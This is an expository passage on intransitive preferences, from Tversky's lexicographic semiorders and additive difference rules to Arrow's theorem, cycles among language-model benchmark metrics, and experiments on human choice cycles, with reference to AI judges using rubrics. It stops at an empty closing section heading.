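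*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes the heuristic more generally, for options with several attributes, and in that form it could apply to an AI judge. Whether the judge's preferences could cycle would depend on the threshold. A tenth of the maximum is 1 point on a ten-point scale, and under the heuristic a difference equal to the threshold is enough to decide. A judge using whole-number scores would therefore ignore no differences, and its preferences could not cycle.

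### Choosing from more than two options

Manzini and Mariotti extend the rule to larger sets through elimination. Each round uses the next criterion and removes every option that trails another remaining option by more than σ. If S is the full set and M₀(S) = S, the options left after round i are:

Mᵢ(S) = {s in Mᵢ₋₁(S) : fᵢ(s) + σ ≥ fᵢ(s′) for every s′ in Mᵢ₋₁(S)}

With σ = 1, the accuracy round removes A, which trails C by 2 points. The clarity round then removes C, so B wins, although A beats B head to head. The procedure picks the same winner whatever order the answers appear in, but its choice between A and B depends on whether C is on the list.

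Manzini and Mariotti also prove that any set of pairwise choices without ties fits some lexicographic semiorder, which makes the rule hard to test. Tversky had thought the rule was probably too restrictive for many situations. The proof uses a separate criterion for each answer. On the first answer's criterion, that answer scores 1, every answer it beats scores −1, and the rest score 0. Only differences greater than 1 count, so this criterion decides exactly the comparisons that the first answer wins. The other answers' criteria, built the same way, decide the remaining comparisons.

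Some lexicographic semiorder would fit even pairwise verdicts decided by coin flips. A match is therefore no evidence that a judge follows the rule, unless the researcher fixed the criteria and scores before seeing the verdicts.

Choices from three or more options can refute the rule without any assumption about criteria. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and A to C, but picks B when offered all three. For B to win, something must eliminate A. B can't, because A leads on the first criterion that separates them, and C can't, because A would have eliminated it first. Manzini and Mariotti turn this reasoning into a condition called Reducibility. In any collection of choice sets, there must be two options x and y such that, whenever the collection includes both a set containing x and y and the same set without y, the judge makes the same choice from each. If the number of options is finite and the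 judge chooses from every possible set of them, the elimination procedure can produce the judge's choices if and only if they satisfy this condition.

Pairwise choices become informative once the criteria are fixed. Birnbaum and Bahra use several sets of gambles that share the same values, so a threshold inferred from one set has to predict choices in another. They also use interactive independence, which requires that if two options are equal on some criterion, changing that shared value does not change the preference between them. An AI judge that satisfies this property and prefers the clearer of two equally accurate answers must still prefer that answer after both lose the same amount of accuracy.

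## Counting or adding up advantages on each criterion

A lexicographic semiorder ignores some of the differences between answers, but a judge's preferences can cycle even if the judge takes account of every difference on every criterion.

### The additive difference rule

Tversky proposed a more general rule in the same 1969 paper. To compare answers x and y, the judge works through three steps:

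1. On each criterion k, find x's lead over y, x_k − y_k. The lead is negative where y is ahead.
2. Apply a function φ_k to the lead, which sets how much a lead of that size counts on that criterion.
3. Add up the results. Prefer x if the sum is positive and y if it is negative.

With n criteria, the judge therefore prefers x to y when

φ_1(x_1 − y_1) + φ_2(x_2 − y_2) + … + φ_n(x_n − y_n) > 0

Tversky required each φ_k to be continuous and increasing, so that a larger lead always counts for more. He also required that φ_k(−d) = −φ_k(d), so that a lead counts as much for x as the same lead would for y.

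If every φ_k simply multiplies the lead by a weight, the sum equals x's weighted total minus y's weighted total. The judge then has one number per answer and can't cycle. Other functions offer no such guarantee. Take the three answers from the lexicographic example, with accuracy and clarity scores of (6, 9) for A, (7, 7) for B and (8, 5) for C. Suppose the judge cubes leads in accuracy and leaves leads in clarity as they are:

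| Comparison | Accuracy lead, cubed | Clarity lead | Sum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | +2 | +1 | A |
| B against C | −1 | +2 | +1 | B |
| A against C | −8 | +4 | −4 | C |

This is the same cycle as before, but with no threshold, so every point of accuracy and clarity affects every comparison. Tversky treated the lexicographic semiorder as a limiting case of the additive difference rule, in which φ for the main criterion stays at zero until the lead reaches the threshold.

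Tversky also gave reasons why people might prefer to compare options one criterion at a time. If one option is slightly better in every respect, this makes its advantage obvious, while evaluating each option separately may hide it. People can also simplify a choice by cancelling out differences of about the same size. A house buyer might decide that one house's better style offsets the other's better location, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

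Tversky expected people to form an overall value for each option when they see the options one at a time, and to compare the options criterion by criterion when they see the criteria one at a time. In an election campaign, for example, each candidate might appear alone and cover all the issues, or the candidates might take turns on each issue. Scoring each option separately resembles the first format, and pairwise judging with a rubric is closer to the second.

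### When the rule is transitive

Tversky proved exactly when the additive difference rule is free of cycles. The answer depends on the number of criteria on which the options can differ:

- With one criterion, the rule is always transitive.
- With two, it is transitive if and only if φ_1(d) = φ_2(td) for some positive number t. The two functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of units.
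- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every φ_k is linear, meaning that it multiplies the lead by a fixed positive weight.

The two-criterion condition explains the cycle in the table, where the judge cubed the leads on one criterion but not the other. If the judge cubed both, it would prefer x whenever a³ + c³ > 0, where a and c are x's leads in accuracy and clarity. This is true exactly when a + c > 0, so the judge would rank answers by their plain totals without calculating them. The totals are 15, 14 and 13, so the ranking would be A, B, C.

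A third criterion removes this escape. Holding any one criterion equal leaves a two-criterion choice, so all the functions must have the same shape, and suitable units make them a single function φ. Now take two small leads a and b, and choose c so that φ(c) = φ(a) + φ(b). Consider three answers with these leads:

- x leads y by (a, b, −c). They tie, because c was chosen to make the sum zero.
- y leads z by (b, −b, 0). They also tie, because the two leads cancel.
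- x therefore leads z by (a + b, 0, −c).

If the rule is transitive, x and z must also tie, so φ(a + b) = φ(c) = φ(a) + φ(b). An increasing function that satisfies this for all such a and b is linear. If φ isn't linear, x and z do not tie for some leads. Tiny changes to the scores can then turn the other two ties into preferences that complete a cycle.

The theorem guarantees that a cycle exists among all possible scores, but the answers a judge sees may not include one. Tversky warned that such cycles might be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, point out that Tversky never specified functions that could precisely explain people's cycles. A judge with slightly curved functions could appear transitive on thousands of ordinary answers.

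### Counting the criteria won

The *TAME* example uses the majority-of-criteria rule, which picks whichever option is ahead on more criteria. In the additive difference formula, this rule makes φ +1 for any lead, −1 for any deficit and 0 for a tie. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a rule of this kind as an extreme non-linear case, since a bigger lead counts no more than a smaller one.

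| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

B beats A on accuracy and clarity, C beats B on accuracy and brevity, and A beats C on clarity and brevity. A judge who prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. The judge has used all three criteria in every comparison and still has no best answer, and each answer has the same total number of wins.

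In each comparison, the winner leads by 1 point on two criteria and trails by 2 points on the third. If a judge applies the same φ to all three criteria, every comparison therefore comes to

2φ(1) − φ(2)

This is zero only if a 2-point lead counts exactly twice as much as a 1-point lead. If it counts less than twice as much, the cycle runs in the same direction as under counting. If it counts more than twice as much, as in regret theory, the cycle runs the other way.

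Counting can produce a cycle even when the totals differ. If A's brevity score rises from 3 to 10, A's total is 13 and the others have 6 each. B still beats A on two of the three criteria, and the cycle remains.

Tversky's theorem doesn't cover counting, because it assumes that a larger lead counts for more. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) discuss a "weak" version of the model, which requires only that a larger lead never count for less. That version allows both thresholds and counting.

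Counting can also be the right rule for some purposes. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who will reward a broker for picking whichever portfolio earns more over the year. The portfolios are independent of each other:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

A earns more than B with probability 2/3, as does B against C, but C earns more than A with probability 5/9. In each two-way choice the broker should pick the likelier winner, and these picks form a cycle. A broker who relied on transitivity would choose A over C and have a lower chance of a reward. This argument assumes that the reward for winning doesn't depend on the margin. A developer who cares how good an answer is would rarely value a narrow lead and a wide one equally.

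### Criteria as voters

The A, B, C example is Condorcet's voting paradox with criteria in place of voters. The answers rank C, B, A on accuracy; B, A, C on clarity; and A, C, B on brevity.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied this kind of reasoning to a single person. May argued that in many economic situations no utility function can represent people's preferences, even approximately. He based this on experimental evidence of circular preferences and a theory that predicts them when people's preferences depend on numerous criteria. Ranyard and colleagues describe Tversky's work as a development of May's ideas.

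May's experimental evidence is more open to dispute than the theory. Tversky listed May's study among those that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. May's report of circular choices and Tversky's description can both be accurate, because a few circular choices can arise by chance.

With enough criteria, counting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, not only three-way cycles. McGarvey (1953) proved this for simple majority voting in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. One construction uses two criteria for each pair. If x should beat y, the first criterion ranks x, then y, then all the other answers in some order. The second ranks the other answers in the reverse order, then x, then y. Both criteria put x above y, but they disagree about every other pair and so cancel out there. Repeating this for every pair gives the desired pattern.

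Counting is therefore as hard to test as a lexicographic semiorder, unless the researcher fixes the criteria and scores in advance.

### Why pass/fail criteria are an exception

Many rubrics consist of items that an answer either meets or fails. Counting can't cycle on such a rubric. Suppose x passes p(x) items, y passes p(y) items, and s of these are the same items. Then x is ahead on p(x) − s items and y is ahead on p(y) − s. The difference between the two counts is

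[p(x) − s] − [p(y) − s] = p(x) − p(y)

The answer ahead on more items is therefore always the one with more passes. An answer's number of passes is a single value that doesn't depend on its rival, so the preferences are transitive.

The exception also covers every additive difference rule, including those that weight the items. A lead on a pass/fail item can only be 1, 0 or −1, so φ_k only gives the item a weight. But the proof requires the judge to pass or fail an answer on the same items whatever it is compared with. It doesn't apply if comparison with a weak answer makes another answer look good enough to pass.

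Three grades are enough for cycles to return, as the scores of 1, 2 and 3 in the A, B, C example show. But a cycle among three answers requires at least three criteria that each give all three answers different grades. On each criterion, a comparison counts as +1 if the first answer named is ahead, −1 if it is behind and 0 if the two are tied. The results for A against B, B against C and C against A then add up to +1 or −1 if all three grades differ, and to 0 otherwise. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each comparison needs a net lead of at least 1, so the criteria must contribute at least 3 in total.

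Adding one or two graded items to a pass/fail rubric therefore can't create a three-way cycle. Coarse grades also make cycles rare. The earlier rate of 5.6% for three unrelated criteria assumed no ties. If grades are spread evenly, ties reduce the rate to about 0.6% on a five-point scale and about 0.06% on a three-point scale.

### Cycles among language models

Benchmarks that record several metrics show whether such rotations occur in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied results from MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, as recorded by the evaluation framework HELM. They treated each metric as a voter, with one model beating another if more metrics favoured it. On formal logic, three older models formed a cycle:

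| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Output length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No AI judge took part in these comparisons, so position bias can't explain the cycle.

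Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this count does not measure how common cycles are. They searched every set of three metrics from a list of six, which also included measures of the models' confidence, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any set. With 20 sets of metrics and 1,540 possible trios of the 22 models, each subject had up to 30,800 chances to be counted.

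Their other results give actual rates. In one analysis they used 83 sets of three to nine models and checked whether the majority preferences within each set were transitive:

| Metrics | Share of cases with transitive majorities |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics and one of time or length | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, time and length | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics were nearly identical, differing only in how strictly they matched a model's output to the correct answer. Two of them could therefore almost always form a majority against time or length. Cycles became common only when three metrics measured different things.

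Across all combinations of three metrics, sets of three models formed cycles in 1.7% of cases. Almost all of these cycles must come from the one-fifth of combinations that include both time and length, which implies a rate of about 8% among those combinations. That is somewhat higher than the 5.6% expected from unrelated criteria, though the estimate is based on only 35 trios of models. A trade-off between accuracy and speed could explain the difference, since it makes the metrics' rankings oppose each other.

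Some of the votes also depend on small differences. In about 19% of the cases with transitive majorities on accuracy, time and length, changes of up to 5% in the models' running times could alter the ranking.

### Arrow's theorem applied to criteria

A developer might hope to find a better way of combining the criteria's rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method has to give something up. Applied to criteria that each rank the answers, Arrow's conditions are:

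- The method accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a transitive overall ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every criterion ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two answers.

With at least three answers and two criteria, no method can satisfy all five conditions. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes the theorem as a formal generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. Counting meets the last three but doesn't always produce a transitive ranking. Strict lexicographic order always produces one, but only because the most important criterion overrules the rest.

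Averaging each answer's ranks breaks the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way on high school world history, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down one place in the speed ranking but left GPT-3.5's rank unchanged, and the two models swapped places overall. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of existing models.

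Adding up scores avoids Arrow's theorem, because its conditions concern rankings and a total also uses the size of each lead. But someone then has to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other, for example how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth. *Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'* discusses how scientists may judge theories on empirical support, explanatory power and simplicity, and assumes that none of these criteria reduces to the others. A total has no clear meaning if the criteria can't be measured on a common scale.

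Gordienko and colleagues instead give up the first condition, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and counting is safe on some of the combinations that remain. Their best-known condition for safe counting is single-peakedness. It requires that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones, with the smallest model ranked highest on speed and a larger one ranked highest on accuracy.

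With three answers, single-peakedness means that at least one answer, M, is not last on any criterion. If the other two are X and Y, any criterion that ranks X above M must put Y last. So if X beats M on most criteria, both X and M beat Y on most criteria, and there is no cycle. The same argument applies if Y beats M. If neither does, M beats both, provided the number of criteria is odd and there are no ties. In the A, B, C example, each answer comes last on one criterion, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

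A second condition, group separability, also prevents cycles when the number of criteria is odd. It requires that any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better. With three models, this means at least one of them is never ranked in the middle. The third condition requires any two metrics to disagree about at most one pair of models, which is realistic only when the metrics measure almost the same thing.

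These conditions are most often met when the criteria largely agree, which is also when a developer least needs several criteria. They can still hold when the criteria conflict, and at least one did in 256 of the 760 cases where accuracy, time and length each favoured a different model. The conditions are also stricter than transitivity requires. With one accuracy metric, time and length, only 39.79% of cases were single-peaked, while about twice as many had transitive majorities.

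Even if the full ranking contains a cycle, one option may still beat all the others. Gordienko and colleagues tested this on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, by comparing seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Counting advantages gave a transitive ranking on only 40 of 80 datasets, but on another 21 one classifier beat all the others. Where no classifier does, they recommend taking the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, then choosing within the group by whatever matters most for the application. If there are only three answers and they form a cycle, that group contains all three, so the choice depends on a single criterion.

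## Whether people choose this way: experiments since 1969

By 1969 at least seven studies had tested whether people's preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and none had found a significant violation. Tversky suspected that the researchers had chosen the wrong options, since a lexicographic semiorder rarely produces a cycle on options picked without it in mind. He designed options on which the rule predicts a cycle, then looked for people who followed the rule.

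### Five gambles

In the first experiment, each gamble offered a single prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Neighbouring gambles differ in their chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. Someone who ignores that difference will choose by the prize, and so prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But A and E differ by about 17 points. If that is enough to decide the choice, the same person prefers E to A, which completes the cycle.

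Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighbouring pairs and on A against E, three times each. He kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but usually preferred E to A. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

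Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. Participant 1, for example, chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60% of the time, and E over A 85% of the time. Tversky's significance tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five participants and the lexicographic semiorder for only one. In an interview afterwards, participant 4 described the rule almost exactly, which is to take the higher prize when the gambles are close and the higher probability when they are far apart. Asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the participant said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

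The spacing of the gambles affected how many people met the screening criterion. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met it on the gambles in the table, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he used smaller prizes that differed by 10 cents instead of 25.

### Choosing between college applicants

The second experiment is the closest human parallel to judging by rubric. Tversky asked 36 undergraduates which of two hypothetical applicants they would admit to a college. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions said that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, that the other two traits had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

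In a preliminary session, the students compared all 45 pairs of ten applicants. The more intelligent an applicant was, the lower they ranked on both other traits. Fifteen students qualified to continue by choosing the less intelligent applicant in at least six of the nine closest pairs and the more intelligent one in at least seven of the ten pairs furthest apart.

Tversky then used each student's 45 choices to estimate the smallest gap in intellectual ability that would decide the choice. This let him tailor the test to each student, which he had not done with the gambles. He made four sets of five new applicants, in which intellectual ability rose in steps of 3, 6, 9 or 12 points. Each student got the set in which a one-step gap was too small to decide the choice and a two-step gap was just large enough. In the set with 3-point steps, intellectual ability rose from 69 to 81, while emotional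 stability fell from 84 to 60 and social facility from 75 to 35. About two weeks after the preliminary session, the students compared every pair in their set three times.

Adding up the choices of all 15 students gives a clear pattern:

| Gap in intellectual ability | Chose the less intelligent applicant | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One step (below threshold) | 140 of 180 | 78% |
| Two steps (at threshold) | 67 of 135 | 50% |
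| Three or four steps (above threshold) | 18 of 135 | 13% |

Each student's majority choices formed cycles in 31% of triples. Tversky calculated that weak stochastic transitivity would lead to about 20% and the lexicographic semiorder to about 30%. The count alone is weak evidence, because coin flips would give 25%. The change from 78% to 13% is stronger evidence, because coin flips would not produce it.

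The majority-of-criteria rule would not produce this pattern either. The less intelligent applicant was ahead on two of the three traits in every pair, so a student who counted traits would always have chosen that applicant. An additive difference rule could explain the pattern if large gaps in intellectual ability counted for disproportionately more than small ones.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can prove. First, students were told which trait was most important and that its scores were unreliable, which comes close to describing the rule. A rubric that ranks its criteria might have a similar effect on a judge. Second, with only three choices per pair, it is hard to rule out that students switched between transitive rankings. In the pooled choices, the win rates around a cycle of any three positions in the sets add up to at most 2.16. The limit for a mixture of transitive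 rankings is 2, and chance could easily produce an excess that small.

None of the students realised that their preferences were intransitive, and a few asked to see the record. One saw it and said "I must have made a mistake somewhere". When Tversky explained the rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

### Reanalysing the same eight people

Later researchers mostly argued about the gambles. Tversky had compared his test statistic with a standard chi-squared distribution. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that this distribution is wrong for a hypothesis made up of inequalities, because the best-fitting transitive probabilities can lie at the edge of what the hypothesis allows. With the correct distribution, only one of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues found that over 20 years, more than 600 publications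 cited Tversky and fewer than 25 cited the correction.

Regenwetter and colleagues also objected to the condition itself, since a person who switches between transitive rankings can violate it. They tested whether a mixture of such rankings could explain each of the eight participants' choices. Six participants had choice rates outside the limits for a mixture, but only participant 3's were significantly outside. Participant 1's rates for the three pairs among A, C and E add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, over the limit of 2. But with 20 choices per pair, a mixture could produce violations as large as this participant's by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34).

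Other methods gave different counts for the same data. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Ranyard and colleagues later repeated the significance test with more accurate methods than Iverson and Falmagne had.

| Analysis | Participants who violated weak stochastic transitivity | Participants whom a mixture of rankings could not explain |
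|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 of 8 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 of 8 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The last two rows are the best guide, because they come from the more recent methods. The extra person in the bottom right cell is participant 6, whose result is borderline at the conventional 5% level. So two or three of the original 18 students probably had cycles that switching between rankings can't explain.

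### A replication without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. They raised the prizes to 2007 values, from $28.00 for gamble A down to $22.40 for E, and again collected 20 choices per pair. They added a set of cash gambles with equal average payoffs and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Each student made 818 choices.

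Each of the 18 students was tested on three sets, and a mixture of rankings failed significantly in only 2 of the 54 cases. A 5% significance test would produce two or three failures by chance, so Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. They reached the same conclusion from pooled data from other studies, in which 4 of 107 sets failed the test. But the two failures in their own experiment came from the same student, on both sets of cash gambles, and both had p-values below 0.01. That looks more like one person with cyclic preferences than two false alarms.

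The replication also shows that counting cycles can be misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's choices into 20 complete rounds and counted the cyclic triples. On the main set of gambles, the student who failed the test had 29 cyclic triples out of 200. Another student had 42, yet a mixture of transitive rankings fitted that student's choice rates perfectly. Many published cycle rates for AI judges are counts of this kind.

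But passing the test doesn't prove that someone is transitive. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of a person whose preferences form a cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and a transitive ranking otherwise. The two cycles cancel out, so the person's choice rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

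The triangle inequality can also fail for someone with a single fixed ranking. Suppose the person errs on 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. The choice rates are then 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as the second adviser's in Regenwetter and colleagues' story. Birnbaum argues that researchers should instead examine whole patterns of choices and estimate error rates from repeated questions.

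### Larger samples

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, took that approach with Tversky's gambles and far more people. Each participant compared every pair twice, with the gambles' positions swapped the second time. If a person makes an error with probability e each time, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32% of answers change, the error rate is 20%. They used these error rates to estimate how many people truly had each pattern of preferences.

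The table shows how many people gave the same cyclic pattern on gambles A, C and E both times:

| Display of probabilities | People | Repeated the predicted cycle | Repeated the opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 417 students | 5 | 5 |
| Numbers, with prizes 100 times larger | 327 students | 1 | 1 |
| Pie charts, with numbers for half the group | 321 students | 6 | 2 |
| Pie charts only | 201 web volunteers | 7 | 0 |
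| Pie charts with numbers | 139 web volunteers | 1 | 0 |

Only 20 of 1,405 people repeated the predicted cycle. In every group, most people preferred the gamble with the higher chance of winning, even when the difference was about 4 percentage points. The priority heuristic, which ignores differences of less than 10 percentage points, therefore made the wrong prediction for seven of the ten pairs.

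After allowing for errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 6% of people who saw only pie charts had cyclic preferences, compared with 1% to 2% of those who also saw numbers. They suggest that people mistook two similar slices for equal ones and so chose the larger prize. This would cause cycles even in someone who always weighed the probability and the prize together. But the way gambles are displayed can't explain all the differences between studies. In an experiment by Budescu and Weiss (1987), 4 of the 11 people who read the gambles as text on a computer screen still met Tversky's screening criterion.

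Two presentations are also too few to detect most people with a moderate tendency to cycle. Tversky's participant 1 made the three choices that form the A–C–E cycle 70%, 60% and 85% of the time. If those choices were independent, the participant would complete the cycle in about 36% of rounds, and in both of two rounds about 13% of the time. The correction for errors helps, but it assumes that everyone in a group has the same error rate on a given pair, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez found that some people made errors much more often than others.

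### Other predictions of the rule

A lexicographic semiorder makes predictions that don't involve cycles. One is interactive independence: changing a chance of winning that two gambles share should not alter the preference between them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested this on the 321 students with two choices:

- a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25, or a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25
- a 95% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25, or a 95% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25

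Someone who compares one feature at a time should choose the same prizes in both cases. But 190 of the 321 students took the safer gamble at 5% and the riskier one at 95% both times they were asked. Of the 37 students who met Tversky's screening criterion for cycles, 26 did the same. This also counts against additive difference rules, because equal probabilities contribute nothing to the sum.

The result is strong evidence against these rules as a general account of how people choose between gambles, but weaker evidence about how they judge applicants or written answers. The probability of winning a prize affects how much the prize is worth, so the two interact, whereas an applicant's emotional stability need not change the value of intellectual ability. People may also compare Tversky's simple gambles differently from gambles with two different prizes.

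Birnbaum (2010) tested two further predictions of lexicographic semiorders. If a difference on the most important feature is large enough to decide a choice, no change in the other features should reverse that choice. And if two differences are each too small to change a choice, the two combined should not change it either. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), these experiments found large and systematic violations of the properties that lexicographic semiorders imply.

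### A threshold or a gradual trade-off

People may compare options one feature at a time even if lexicographic semiorders don't describe their choices. Ranyard, Montgomery, Konstantinidis and Taylor (2020) refitted Tversky's data and six replications with a simplified additive difference model. A version of the model that implies cycles fitted six of Tversky's eight participants and four of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' replication.

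In 2024, Ranyard and colleagues compared this model directly with a threshold model that includes lexicographic semiorders. Both models use the fact that Tversky's gambles are evenly spaced. If two gambles are d steps apart, the simplified additive difference model sets the strength of preference for the larger prize at

s = a₀ + a₁d

and the probability of choosing it at 1 / (1 + e^−s). When a₁ is negative, a person's preference shifts gradually from the larger prize to the better chance of winning as the gambles get further apart. If s changes sign between one step and four, the person's preferences cycle. In the threshold model, s has one value below the threshold and another above it, so the shift is sudden.

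Participant 1's choices show the difference. The table gives the share of choices for the larger prize, averaged over all pairs the same distance apart:

| Steps apart | Actual choices | Gradual model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The gradual model is closer at every distance, although it has two adjustable numbers and the threshold model has three.

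Ranyard and colleagues applied the gradual and threshold models to Tversky's study and four replications, which had 116 participants in total. They had no data to fit for 26 of these people, whom the original researchers had screened out. Bayes factors supported a model with cycles for 41 people. Among these, they favored the gradual model for 31 and the threshold model for 4, and did not clearly favor either for the other 6. Significance tests gave a similar result, favoring the gradual model for 23 people and the threshold model for 2, with 9 undecided.

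This is good evidence against a fixed threshold, but a threshold that varies from one choice to the next would also produce a gradual shift. Participant 1's averages would fit someone who ignored one-step differences 81% of the time, two-step differences 65% of the time, and so on. Ranyard and colleagues did not fit a model with a varying threshold, but they note that other researchers have successfully fitted different probabilistic lexicographic semiorders to several of the same participants. Recordings of people thinking aloud suggest that they compared the gambles feature by feature, but only one person clearly described weighing the differences against each other.

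The cycles were fairly stable within individuals. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used a person's choices in one session or set of gambles to predict whether that person would cycle in another. Bayes factors supported cycles for 20 of the 29 people they expected to cycle, but for only 5 of the other 31.

Three of the replications did not screen their participants, so they give the fairest estimate of how common the cycles are. Bayes factors favoured a model with cycles for 31 of the 77 people in these studies. For 19 of the 77, about a quarter, the fitted choice rates also broke the triangle inequality, so switching between transitive rankings could not explain those rates unless people also made errors. None of the 19 came from Regenwetter and colleagues' replication, 8 came from a study of 29 people, and 11 came from one of 30.

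### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles with new lotteries. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three lotteries, with three equally likely prizes in each lottery. The students compared every pair in each set twice and later played one of their choices for real money. The fourth set produced the most cycles:

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average |
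|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

On this set, 59% of the students' choice patterns were cycles the first time and 60% the second. Most students preferred X to Z, Z to the certain £10, and the certain £10 to X.

Switching between transitive rankings can't explain a rate this high. If a person draws a new ranking for every choice, the chance of a cycle in either direction is greatest when all three win rates are 2/3, which makes it (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three.

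Cycles were the most common pattern in three of the ten new sets. In the eleventh set, a control with more conventional lotteries, only 6% of patterns were cycles. The cycle rate fell from about 60% to 21% when Butler and Pogrebna made small changes to the prizes, raising X's lowest from £3 to £5 and changing Z's to £30, £3 and £3.

Over the ten new sets, the average rate of cycling was 26.5%, about what coin flips would give. But the half of the students whose answers changed least between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other half, whereas random error would cause the opposite pattern.

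Butler and Pogrebna had based the lotteries on the rule of always choosing the lottery more likely to pay the higher prize. Someone following that rule in the set above would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The students' choices did cycle, but most of the cycles ran the other way, as regret theory predicts, so the rule doesn't explain them.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated how many of these cycles remained after allowing for errors. The evidence was convincing in three of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of students truly had the more common cycle. The 51% estimate, for the set in the table, is less certain because the model fitted that set poorly. Still, 26 of the 100 students repeated that cycle, and none repeated the opposite one.

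These were group results, so a few students might have cycled consistently or many might have done so occasionally. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment, 22 people chose between lotteries of the same design, making each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen changed their preferences during the study, so a person may cycle in some weeks and not in others.

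### How common stable cycles are

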